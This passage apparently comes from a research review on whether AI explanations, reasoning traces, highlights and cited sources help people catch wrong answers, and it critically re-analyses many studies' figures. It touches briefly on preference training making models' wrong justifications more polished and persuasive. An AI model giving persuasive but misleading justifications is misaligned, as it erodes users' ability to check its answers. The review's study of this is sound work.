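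The trivia materials contain at least one mistake. A published example treats the statement that a plane's black box is black as true and the reply that it is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. The figures above are for headlines only.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that live conversations with a model were substantially more persuasive than a one-line hint that gave the answer. Across four experiments, people answered questions, received advice on five of them and could then change their answers. Only 5 of the 30 questions were about facts, and the rest covered physics, probability and logic. Arguing for the truth made the model more persuasive only when participants were already very confident in their own answer. Otherwise, an argument's persuasiveness was a poor guide to whether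 it was right, as the persuasion view predicts.

The most favourable evidence comes from *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues, 2024). In this study, 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists judged eight news items, first alone and then with the output of a supposed AI system. One group saw only a truthfulness rating, one also saw highlighted text and a readability score, and one also saw a written explanation. The rating was deliberately wrong for two of the eight items.

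Crowdworkers' accuracy rose from 73% alone to 82% with the system, which was better than the system's own 75%. Journalists' accuracy barely changed, going from 88% to 89%. These figures combine all three versions of the system, so a good part of the benefit may have come from the rating rather than the explanations. Schmitt and colleagues credit the written explanations with bringing crowdworkers close to the journalists' level, because the difference between the two was not significant in the group that saw those explanations (p = 0.32). But that group included only ten journalists, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected. The difference was not significant in the group with no explanation either (p = 0.06). The paper does not directly test whether crowdworkers were more accurate with the written explanation than with the rating alone.

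The explanations were also better than most models would produce. People prepared them, drawing on the kind of material that professional fact-checkers publish, and the researchers describe them as an idealised version of what a future system might write. Even so, accuracy on the two mislabelled items fell after participants saw the system's output, and crowdworkers followed the wrong ratings more than journalists did. In *Beyond Transparency*, a later paper on a study of 406 people, Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues (2025) concluded that explanations made the system seem clearer and more useful but did not consistently improve performance.

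Other results are mixed. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites an experiment in which fact-checks written by a language model did not help readers tell true headlines from false ones. According to Palod and colleagues, Kim and colleagues found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. But Sun reports that in the windmill study, where readers could open the two documents, explanations did not increase over-reliance compared with no explanation.

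### Exam problems that readers cannot check

Palod and colleagues tested more kinds of explanation than anyone else here, but not on factual claims. Their 125 participants, all with a high-school education, judged DeepSeek R1's answers to hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek R1 is a reasoning model whose traces are public. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

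Participants were split into five groups of about 25 people. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw one of the following: the full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided explanation of why the answer was correct, or a two-sided explanation of why it might or might not be correct. A different model wrote the one-sided and two-sided explanations after the answer had been produced.

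The published results do not support the contrast in the paper's abstract between types of explanation. According to the abstract, traces and one-sided explanations were persuasive but not informative, and only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

The paper reports precision, which is the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall, which is the share of right answers that readers accepted. Imagine 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. With a one-sided explanation, recall was 75%, so readers accept 75 of the right answers. Precision was 56.2%, so these 75 are 56.2% of everything they accept, and the total is 75 / 0.562, or about 133. The other 58 must be wrong answers. In general, when half the answers are right,

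wrong answers accepted = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

The same calculation for each group gives:

| What readers saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) | "False trust" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 8 | 47% |
| One-sided explanation | 75% | 58% | 17 | 44% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 13 | 44% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 21 | 42% |
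| Reasons for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 | 41% |

Another table in the paper gives the share of wrong answers accepted directly, and its figures are within about a point of these.

Readers with the full trace and readers with the two-sided explanation were equally accurate, at 60.4%. Because half the answers were right, this means that both groups accepted right answers 20.8 percentage points more often than wrong ones. They differed in how readily they accepted an answer. Compared with readers who saw only the answer, those with the trace accepted many more right answers and hardly any more wrong ones, whereas text that merely persuades would be expected to increase both. Readers with the two-sided explanation showed a smaller increase in right answers accepted, but they also accepted fewer wrong ones. That is preferable if accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one.

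The last column shows the paper's measure of false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest for people who saw no explanation, despite the statement in the introduction that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased it. According to a footnote on this high figure, these participants may have known too little to judge an answer without an explanation. That is plausible, but it implies that every kind of explanation gave readers some useful information.

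The significance tests leave most of this open because they compare each group only with the group given two-sided explanations, so none compares a trace or a one-sided explanation with no explanation. People with two-sided explanations were more accurate than people with only the answer (p = 0.032) and accepted fewer wrong answers than people with one-sided explanations (p = 0.017). They did not accept significantly fewer wrong answers than people with the trace (p = 0.139) or only the answer (p = 0.156). Each outcome involved four comparisons, and a Bonferroni correction would raise even the two significant p-values above 0.05.

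People were poor judges of which explanations helped them. They rated the one-sided explanation as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer 83% of the time, more than any other kind, even though a separate model had written it afterwards. Only 56.5% of ratings for the trace were positive. People accepted the answer 87% of the time when they found the trace helpful and 36% of the time when they did not, but their judgements were right less often when they found it helpful (56%, compared with 67%). They may have taken an unhelpful trace as a warning, since most of the answers that came with one were wrong.

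### Arguments on both sides

Si and colleagues' two-sided condition shows the same trade-off on factual claims. Giving readers a case for each side, instead of GPT-3.5's ordinary explanation, significantly raised their accuracy from 35% to 56% when the model's ordinary verdict was wrong, but significantly lowered it from 87% to 73% when that verdict was right. At GPT-3.5's actual error rate, readers' overall accuracy works out to about 69%, somewhat less than with the ordinary explanation. Readers were also not significantly more accurate than with the Wikipedia paragraphs, whether GPT-3.5's ordinary verdict was right or wrong.

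Hiding the verdict may explain part of the change. Readers of the two-sided version had to decide for themselves which case was better, whereas readers in Palod and colleagues' study still saw the model's answer above the arguments.

Readers mostly relied on which side seemed stronger, and that can fail when a model invents a fact to support the weaker case. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history with 2,326 wins as a manager. The case for the claim repeated that he was third, while the case against gave his correct rank, fifth. Neither text shows which rank is right, so a reader without the source has to guess.

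In other cases readers could tell from the explanations which side was weaker. GPT-3.5 sometimes agreed with a claim it was supposed to refute, and about a quarter of readers' comments mentioned that both sides had reached the same conclusion. Palod and colleagues give an example in which the model correctly evaluates an integral. The reasons against its answer only list mistakes that someone might make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, and the solution contains none of them. A careful reader could take that as a sign that the answer is right. But the reasons depend on the model's own view of the problem, so they will mislead the reader when the model is confidently wrong.

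Debate lets the two sides answer each other. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite verdicts on a factual claim, citing reference sources, and a human judge could question either of them. Overall, debate helped people assess the claims, and Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) also report a benefit for people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The 2025 experiment compared debate with a single adviser who argued for an assigned verdict, right or wrong. It is easier to improve on a one-sided adviser than on the sources themselves, and two-sided explanations failed to improve on the sources in Si and colleagues' experiment.

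## Does arranging the explanation as a structured chain help?

Structured layouts sometimes help people find faulty steps in mathematics and logic problems, but the results are mixed and few of them concern factual claims. In one experiment, extra structure led people to accept more wrong answers.

Turning prose into a chain can change the layout, as when the same sentences become numbered steps or boxes joined by arrows. It can also add information, such as a source for each fact or a note that someone has checked it. If readers do better with a chain, either change could be the reason. A developer can easily change the layout of any explanation, but has to obtain new information before adding it.

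### The same reasoning in a new layout

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 university students to look for planted errors in solutions to school arithmetic problems. One group read plain text. The other three groups used interactive displays, which showed the reasoning as separate steps of text, as lines resembling code, or as a graph that linked each quantity to the ones calculated from it. Each student judged ten solutions and named the faulty step in any that seemed wrong.

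| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty steps identified |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Separate steps of text | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Code-like lines | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% |

These accuracy figures can be misleading because the pool held 450 wrong solutions and only 50 right ones. Each student saw nine wrong solutions and one right one, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than the graph group scored.

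The figures do show that the graph group rejected more wrong solutions. If readers accept a share r of the right solutions and reject a share s of the wrong ones, then

accuracy = 0.1r + 0.9s

Since r must lie between 0 and 1, s was between 84% and 95% with the graph and between 71% and 82% with plain text. But the graph may also have made students more suspicious of right solutions, and each student saw only one right solution, which is too few to tell. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the interactive formats promote more appropriate reliance, but this design cannot establish that. Students with the graph were also better at naming the faulty step, which is the best evidence that they were not just more suspicious. Each solution had four to seven steps, so a suspicious reader who guessed would usually pick the wrong one.

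The experiment also does not show which feature helped. All three interactive displays kept the problem visible beside the solution, summarised its key quantities and gave each variable its own colour. The three did not differ significantly, so there is no firm reason here to prefer a graph to well-presented text. Students with the graph were about seven seconds faster per solution than those with plain text, but this difference was not significant either.

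In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of layout better. They had a language model build a map of the argument for each answer, then produced both a text and a graph from that map, so the two versions had the same content. Their 204 participants answered 15 puzzles, read the model's reasoning for each one and could then change their answer. The model had argued for a wrong answer in five of the puzzles.

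About half the participants got logic puzzles in words, such as working out the order of seven objects from a list of clues. On these puzzles, the graph reduced the share of wrong answers that people accepted by 14 percentage points and raised the share that they replaced with the right answer by 13 points. The benefit came entirely from the hard puzzles, where the two effects were 20 and 18 points.

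The graph probably also led these readers to reject some right answers. The model was wrong on four of the ten hard puzzles, so a 20-point drop in the share of wrong answers accepted should by itself have raised the share of good decisions by about 8 points. It rose by 5.7, which was not quite significant (p = 0.064). The difference implies that the share of right answers rejected rose by roughly 4 points.

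The other participants got visual puzzles, in which they had to find the missing figure in a grid. With the graph, they made good decisions 16.5 points less often than with text, rejected right answers 19 points more often and corrected wrong answers 23 points less often. Wang and colleagues suggest that the graph turned a picture into abstract statements, so people had to keep the grid in mind while they worked through the boxes and arrows.

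The kind of error may also matter. Wang and colleagues found that the model's arguments for wrong answers to word puzzles tended to draw bad inferences from sound evidence, while those for visual puzzles often misdescribed the picture. A graph displays inferences, so it should help more with bad inferences than with misdescriptions. This can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't account for the right answers that people rejected.

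People preferred the layout that worked worse for them. They found the graph less satisfying and more work on word puzzles, but more satisfying and more helpful on visual puzzles. A fact-checking service that chose its layout by user ratings could therefore easily choose the wrong one. Exploratory results also suggest that on word puzzles, the graph mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

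In *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025), 18 people described a model's reasoning more accurately, and with less perceived effort, when they used either of two structured displays instead of the raw trace. Understanding reasoning is different from catching its errors, though, and the study did not measure whether the displays helped people spot wrong answers. The researchers had also tried a graph with four experts, but dropped it because crossing lines made long traces hard to follow. That problem is less likely with a seven-step arithmetic solution.

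### Highlights that link an answer to its source

A simpler kind of structure connects each statement in an answer to the words it relies on. *HoT* (Highlighted Chain of Thought; Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) had models mark the key facts in a question and then mark the same facts where they reappeared in the answer. Readers saw each fact in the same colour in both places.

The researchers tested the highlights on 63 students. Half of the questions were arithmetic problems. The other half were about a passage supplied with the question, which is closer to checking a claim against a document. The pool contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. One group saw the highlights and the other saw the same text without them, so the comparison isolates the effect of the highlighting.

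| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Right answers accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 45.2% | 27.8% |
| Gap (points) | 39 | 51 |

Students worked about 25% faster with highlights but were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. They accepted more answers of both kinds, but the evidence for an increase is stronger for wrong answers. If the spreads that Nguyen and colleagues report are standard deviations across students, and the groups were about equal in size, the increase is about 2.6 standard errors for wrong answers and 0.9 for right ones.

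A scoring rule may have exaggerated both differences. Students had two minutes per question, and the researchers counted running out of time as a judgement that the answer was wrong. Students without highlights were slower and so probably ran out of time more often. Each timeout was scored as correct if the answer was wrong and incorrect if it was right, whether or not the student had found an error.

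Two of the wrong answers that students accepted show how highlights can mislead. One question asked how many field goals a kicker made in the last quarter of an American football game. The passage described three, but the model highlighted and counted only two. Its answer matched the highlighted text, so readers could see the mistake only by checking the unhighlighted text. In the other case, the model highlighted the right numbers but calculated 17 × 241 as 4,100 instead of 4,097. The colours correctly showed where the numbers came from, but not whether the multiplication was right.

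Nguyen and colleagues still expect highlights to help overall, because models are usually right. They estimate readers' accuracy as

P = M × H₁ + (1 − M) × H₂

where M is the share of the model's answers that are right, H₁ is readers' accuracy on right answers and H₂ is their accuracy on wrong ones. With the figures above, highlights raise P whenever M is more than about 75%. At M = 90%, readers would be right 81.5% of the time with highlights and 78.2% without. But they would be right 90% of the time if they accepted everything, and the highlights would let through 45 of every 100 wrong answers instead of 28. The estimate is therefore a weak argument for highlights if readers are there to catch errors. Nguyen and colleagues themselves warn that highlights can create a false sense of reliability.

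### A score for how well a justification exposes errors

Overall accuracy can hide a failure to catch errors, as it can with prose explanations. Zhu and colleagues therefore proposed a measure called balanced verifiability. A rater, who may be a person or a model, first judges an answer without the justification and then judges it with the justification. The first judgement and the truth divide the answers into four cells:

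- wrong answers that the rater at first accepted
- wrong answers that the rater at first rejected
- right answers that the rater at first rejected
- right answers that the rater at first accepted

If v₁ to v₄ are the rater's accuracy in these cells once the justification is available, then

balanced verifiability = (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄) / 4

Suppose that a model gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and that a rater judges them as follows:

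| Answer | First judgement | Number of answers | Judged correctly with the justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepted | 8 | 2 (25%) |
| Wrong | Rejected | 12 | 6 (50%) |
| Right | Rejected | 20 | 18 (90%) |
| Right | Accepted | 60 | 57 (95%) |

The rater judged 72 answers correctly at first and 83 with the justification, but rejected only 8 of the 20 wrong answers with the justification, compared with 12 before. Balanced verifiability is (0.25 + 0.50 + 0.90 + 0.95) / 4 = 0.65. A rater who accepted everything would score 0.5, however often the model was right.

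The measure is good for comparing justifications, but it does not show whether a justification is better than none. The first judgements always score 0.5, because by definition they are all wrong in two of the cells and all right in the other two. In the example, the score is well above 0.5 even though the justification made the rater worse at catching errors.

Most of Zhu and colleagues' results come from three small commercial models acting as raters. To compare the models' judgements with people's, the researchers recruited 19 university students and used 40 answers to competition mathematics problems. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa between models and students was 0.501 with the justification. Without it, kappa was 0.481 when the models could reason before judging and only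 0.065 when they could not. Values around 0.5 are usually considered moderate agreement, although the researchers call them high.

None of the 40 problems was a factual question, so the study does not show whether the model raters resemble people on such questions. A model may have learned a fact that a person would have to look up, or it may make the same error that produced the wrong answer. The justifications did not help the students, who judged 83.6% of answers correctly without them and 80.9% with them.

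### Polished wrong answers

Zhu and colleagues used the measure to follow two small open models through their training. One was Tulu 3.1, which first learned to imitate example answers and then went through preference training, which rewards answers that people prefer. The clearest change was in school arithmetic, among the wrong answers that raters had at first accepted. Tulu's justifications led raters to correct 71.7% of these mistakes before preference training, 60.2% afterwards, and 65.6% in the finished model. The researchers attribute the drop to more polished justifications.

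That is plausible, but the model got different problems wrong before and after preference training, as Tulu's accuracy on these problems rose from 66% to 82%. The remaining errors were probably on harder problems, where a mistake may be difficult to see however the model words its answer. The effect also varied by subject. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many academic fields, the corresponding figure rose from 28.6% to 29.9%. Developers can also train models specifically to give answers that are easy to check, as in the prover-verifier games that Zhu and colleagues cite.

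### Numbered steps compared with checked facts

The same researchers then tried to make justifications more useful by rewriting them, without changing the answers. In one version, a small model turned each justification into numbered steps, with one calculation, factual claim or deduction per step. This is close to an evidence chain but adds no sources. In a second version, the small model compared the answer with other answers to the same question and pointed out disagreements. In a third, used only for factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim, and the small model added a visible note after any claim the stronger model found false or could not verify.

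The table gives the change in balanced verifiability across three models. TruthfulQA is a set of questions about common misconceptions.

| Rewriting | School arithmetic | Competition mathematics | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered steps | −0.047 to −0.017 | −0.010 to +0.030 | +0.002 to +0.037 | −0.014 to +0.022 |
| Comparison with other answers | +0.027 to +0.083 | +0.024 to +0.061 | 0 to +0.036 | −0.069 to +0.007 |
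| Note on each doubtful fact | Not tested | Not tested | +0.045 to +0.086 | +0.026 to +0.069 |

Numbered steps gave no consistent gain, and they lowered the score for all three models on school arithmetic. This seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' result on the same kind of problem, but a model doesn't lose its place in a block of text as a person might, so it has less to gain from a clearer layout. The rewriting may also have hidden some errors, since the small model was told to spell out steps that the original had skipped.

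Some of the small gains on factual questions mask a shift in two models, where numbered steps partly just persuaded raters to accept answers, whether right or wrong. With numbered steps, raters caught fewer of Tulu's wrong MMLU answers but accepted more of the right ones they had at first rejected, so the average hardly changed (+0.002). The same happened with OLMo 2, the other model the researchers had followed through training.

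The notes on individual facts raised the score in all six comparisons, by 0.026 to 0.086. For Llama 3.1, another small model, raters corrected 29% of their mistaken acceptances on MMLU with the original justification and 51% with the notes. The new information probably caused the improvement, since numbered steps alone had achieved much less.

However, the stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked each claim from memory rather than against documents, and it had also seen the question and the full answer. One of the claims could be that a particular option is correct, and the note would then just give a better model's opinion of the final answer. The study has no condition in which raters received only that opinion, so it shows that outside information helps, but not that attaching it to individual facts works better than adding a single warning.

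The models' own confidence was a poor substitute. Zhu and colleagues rewrote the answers with the lowest model confidence to sound uncertain, and varied the share of answers they rewrote. Usually the best policy was to hedge all the answers or none, and the gain was typically below 0.02. If confidence tracked correctness, hedging only the low-confidence answers should have worked best.

### Why a visible step exposes an arithmetic slip but not a false fact

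A reader can often find a faulty inference from the chain alone. For example, a reader can reject the step 17 × 241 = 4,100 without doing the whole multiplication, because seven times one is seven, so the product must end in 7.

*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a false premise. A model has to calculate how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. It gives the launch year as 1992 and correctly subtracts this from 2025 to get 33. But Hubble was launched in 1990, so the answer should be 35. Checking the subtraction won't reveal the error, so the reader has to know the launch date or look it up.

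The first premises in a school arithmetic problem are the numbers in the question, which are true by stipulation, so any error must come after them, where a careful reader can find it. But a chain about the real world starts from claims that each need their own evidence. Zhu and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why comparing several answers helped with mathematics but not consistently with facts. Contradictions between calculations can reveal an error, but if a model has learned a common misconception, its other answers may repeat it.

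A chain can still help readers check facts by showing them what to look up. "Hubble was launched in 1992" is easier to check on its own line than in a long paragraph. Readers may also already know that a premise is false, as with the claim that animals have six legs. But the benefit depends on the reader's knowledge or willingness to search, and the neat subtraction that follows the launch date may make searching seem unnecessary.

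Setting out the windmill explanation as a chain makes its faulty generalisation easier to notice, but the reader still needs the document to find out that the quotation is misattributed.

Chen and colleagues built a system that checks facts and inferences separately. For factual claims, it searches the web for evidence. For inferences, it translates the premises and conclusion into formal logic, and a program tests whether the conclusion follows. On 13 reasoning traces annotated by people, it found on average 80% of the faulty steps, but only 31% of the steps it flagged were faulty. The researchers accepted many false alarms in order to miss fewer errors, so readers have to separate the real errors from the false alarms. Sixteen people who tried the system rated it highly for finding errors, but the study did not measure their accuracy or compare them with people who read plain text.

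One of these users found an error by following the links back from the answer to the model's original remark. The model had to find a baseball player's statistics from 1977. It first recalled some figures with remarks such as "but I'm not sure", then repeated them in later steps without the doubt, although it had found no new evidence. If the system had kept only the final wording of each fact, the figures would have looked as well established as anything else in the chain, and the user might have missed the error.

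## Do readers trust the verdict more, and do they open the evidence?

Readers often rate an answer more highly when it comes with an explanation or sources, but they seldom open the sources unless they are very easy to reach. Ratings are a poor guide to behaviour. In one experiment, sources made readers more confident but led them to accept fewer wrong answers.

Trust here means what people report on a questionnaire, reliance means whether they accept the verdict, and checking means whether they open the evidence. People who are short of time may accept a verdict without trusting it much.

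### Evidence one click away

The windmill study measured all of these. Warren and colleagues divided their 208 participants into three groups of about 70. One group read explanations of the verdict, one read explanations of the model's uncertainty, and one saw only the verdict and the certainty score. Everyone had five minutes per claim and could open the two documents behind each verdict by clicking boxes in the same window.

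| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts used | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Wrong verdicts used | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Gap (points) | 37 | 39 | 37 |
| Trust in the system (10 to 50) | 33.9 | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| Helpfulness of the explanations (1 to 5) | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| People who opened both documents for every claim | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The type of explanation had no significant effect on trust or on use of the verdicts. The study was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a smaller one, such as the seven-point difference between the two kinds of explanation in people's use of wrong verdicts. People found both kinds more helpful than the bare restatement, but their decisions did not reflect this.

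Explanations clearly reduced checking. Overall, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, but the share was much higher among those who had no explanation to read. The people who skipped documents did not use noticeably more wrong verdicts, so they may have skipped documents they didn't need. Only three of the 208 participants never opened any evidence. Participants said they had used the evidence in 71% of their decisions with explanations of the verdict, 65% with explanations of the uncertainty and 68% with no explanation.

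Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the evidence kept the explanations from causing over-reliance. This is plausible, but their experiment couldn't test it because every participant had the evidence. In Si and colleagues' experiment, readers given both an explanation and the source paragraphs still accepted most of the wrong verdicts.

An exploratory analysis in Sun's thesis found that participants used the verdict in 50% of the decisions in which they reported relying on evidence and in 64% of the others. Evidence may have made them more sceptical of the verdict. But the analysis does not separate correct verdicts from incorrect ones, so participants may have become more sceptical of both.

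The certainty score also influenced people, who used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones. This did not help them, because the researchers had chosen the eight claims so that certainty was unrelated to correctness. For example, the system gave a high certainty score to its wrong verdict that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics.

Some features of the study make its results hard to apply to ordinary use. The researchers edited the explanations by hand to give them a similar structure and length, and added references to the evidence or the certainty score where the model had left them out. They also hid the names of the sources and told participants to treat all the evidence as reasonably reliable. Many participants complained about the missing names, and some looked for other signs of quality, especially statistics. Outside the experiment, readers have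 to judge whether a source is reliable as well as whether it supports the verdict.

Participants also faced an unusual choice between using the verdict and doing more research, so someone who thought a verdict was probably right but wanted another source counted as not using it. The researchers adopted this wording after early test sessions in which people read the evidence and paid little attention to the system's output.

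### Did distrust lead people to check?

People who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations more (r = 0.26) and the evidence less (r = −0.29). Both correlations are weak, with trust accounting for only 7% to 8% of the variation. One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". But participants rated their trust after judging all eight claims, so using the evidence could also have lowered their trust by revealing the system's mistakes.

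A further result cannot be right as published. Across all participants, trust went with using more of the verdicts (r = 0.43). Within each of the three groups, however, the correlation was negative (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). Such a reversal can happen, because

overall covariance = average covariance within groups + covariance between the groups' averages

The groups' averages differed by less than two points on the trust scale and by only six percentage points in use of the verdicts, which is far too little for the last term to outweigh the negative ones. At least one set of correlations must therefore contain an error, and Sun's thesis repeats both sets. The positive figure is more believable, since it would be strange if people who trusted the system more relied on it less.

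### How sources can help readers who never open them

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and sources separately. Their 308 participants each answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They had help from a fictional model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Theta gave either an answer alone or an answer with an explanation, three links, or both.

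| What Theta gave | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | −11 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | −5 |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 5 |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 3 |

The gap is negative for bare answers because the researchers picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers tended to sound more plausible than its right ones.

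Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, so readers did not become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, though they still accepted five out of six wrong answers. Sources, by contrast, raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. When readers got an explanation as well as sources, most of the drop in acceptance of wrong answers disappeared.

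Readers rated the explanations as equally good justifications whether the answer was right or wrong (5.5 out of 7 in both cases). When a wrong answer came with sources but no explanation, readers' confidence in their own final answer rose from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7, although 68% of those final answers were wrong.

Readers noticed some bad explanations. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil gave the answer as yes but listed populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Readers accepted 70% of the wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. This comparison is rough because the explanations belonged to different questions. Readers in Si and colleagues' study also used contradictions to catch errors.

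When Theta supplied links, readers opened at least one of them only 22% to 28% of the time. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened any. Another 45 opened at least one every time they could, and these 45 accounted for more than half of the answers that anyone checked.

Sources nevertheless seem to have helped some readers who left them unopened. When Theta was wrong, readers gave the right answer 19.5% of the time without sources, 24.2% of the time with sources they did not open, and 37.0% of the time with sources they opened. Readers left the sources unopened in three quarters of these cases. The improvement over having no sources therefore divides as follows:

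- unopened sources: 0.75 × (24.2 − 19.5) ≈ 3.5 points
- opened sources: 0.25 × (37.0 − 19.5) ≈ 4.4 points

Over two fifths of the benefit came from cases in which nobody read the evidence. A link may be informative even if it is never opened. Readers could see that the links for the Brazil question led to the CIA World Factbook and to population statistics, and Warren and colleagues suggest that the credibility of such sources may matter more than what the pages contain. But readers accepted fewer wrong answers, whereas credibility alone should have made them accept more.

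Kim and colleagues suggest instead that sources encourage slower, more careful thought. Readers did spend longer on answers with sources, but almost all the extra time came from those who opened them, who took 2.1 minutes per question. Readers who left the sources unopened took 1.08 minutes, compared with an average of about 1.02 for answers without sources, and a difference of about four seconds is weak evidence of more careful thought.

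The 4.7-point benefit of unopened sources may also be partly chance, since it is less than two standard errors by a rough calculation. But careful people may be more likely to open sources. If so, those who left them unopened were less careful than average, and the comparison understates how much the sources helped them. It would also overstate the benefit of reading the sources.

Readers who opened the sources still accepted 63% of the wrong answers, even though the researchers had confirmed that all the sources were real and relevant. Sources that do not exist or do not support the answer could be worse than none if readers take their presence as a sign that the answer is right.

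Many people also assume that sources and explanations show how the model worked. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT, and nine interpreted its responses as at least partly faithful explanations. One thought a citation implied that the information had come from that source. Readers may trust a citation because they assume this, but nothing on the screen can confirm it.

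### How often people open sources

The rate depends heavily on the setting, and researchers count it in different ways:

| Setting | How often people checked |
|---|---|
| Short documents in the same window (Warren and colleagues) | 64% of people opened both for every claim |
| Links to web pages in an experiment (Kim and colleagues) | Readers opened at least one for 22% to 28% of answers |
| References in nine commercial chatbots (Ouyang and Narechania) | About 12% for ChatGPT, the highest of the nine |
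| Google's AI summaries in everyday use (Chapekis and colleagues) | 1% of visits led to a click on a cited source |

The chatbot figures come from Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*. They asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers but did not mention the references. The students rarely used the references, yet their average satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4 out of 5. The sample is too small to compare the chatbots reliably.

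*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence about ordinary behaviour. It analyses 91,121 visits to Google search pages by 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of searches produced an AI summary. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They also ended their browsing session more often when there was a summary (26% compared with 16%). These differences remained after the researchers accounted for search wording and each person's habits, although the records cannot prove that the summaries caused them.

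The 1% figure probably understates how often people check claims they doubt, because most searches are not attempts to verify anything and the researchers counted clicks only on the first three sources in each summary. It is still far below the 64% in the windmill study. Kim and colleagues' own results show how much observation matters. People opened sources for 64% of the answers when a researcher watched them think aloud, and for 26% in the online experiment.

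People describe themselves as more diligent than these records suggest. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who use chatbots at least monthly. Only 39 said they never verify the answers, and 14 said they always do. In a UK survey by the Association of Online Publishers, reported by The Brussels Times, 26% of users said they click on chatbots' links to verify information. The surveys and the browsing records don't necessarily conflict, because someone who checks one answer in a hundred can truthfully say they check sometimes.

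The publishers' survey also suggests why people leave links unopened. 90% of respondents said they would believe the chatbot if they recognised its source as trustworthy, compared with 10% if they recognised it as untrustworthy. These readers would judge an answer by the name of its source without reading the source, so they would miss an answer that misreports a good one. Publishers have a commercial interest in the subject, and respondents were describing what they think they would do.

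### First impressions

Small signs of reliability can change readers' ratings before they check anything. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that people rated a chatbot's answers as more trustworthy when they came with citations. In *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* (McVerry, 2026), a study of 291 people, some saw fact-checking labels that gave the evidence against a post or noted its suspicious wording, and others saw labels with no reason. People preferred some explanation to none. Neither result shows that readers made better judgements.

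In a much larger experiment, Warren, Eser and colleagues showed each of 5,151 US adults a single screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half the answers were wrong. Some screenshots included a label of high or low confidence, a percentage or icons for sources, and others had none of these. Participants rated the answer, learned whether it was correct, and then rated the chatbot again.

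At first, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. They rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 out of 5 and wrong answers at 3.63. Signs of confidence affected ratings just as much, with averages of 3.77 for high confidence and 3.62 for low. The researchers assigned these signs regardless of correctness, so the signs could mislead people as much as the content of the answer informed them.

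Trust differed little between the types of indicator. People trusted answers with a confidence label or source icons slightly more than answers with a percentage, but not significantly more than answers with no indicator. Once people learned whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on trust, while correctness had a very large effect. Among people who had seen some sign of confidence, trust rose by 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 points after a wrong one.

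First impressions still matter, because people often act on them and in ordinary use nobody tells them the correct answer. The experiment did not test whether participants would act on theirs, because they only rated a screenshot and could not open the sources behind the icons.

In interviews for the same project, eight people disagreed about what a confidence score meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that matched its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already verified the answer, so it did not need checking again.

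### A button for checking the answer

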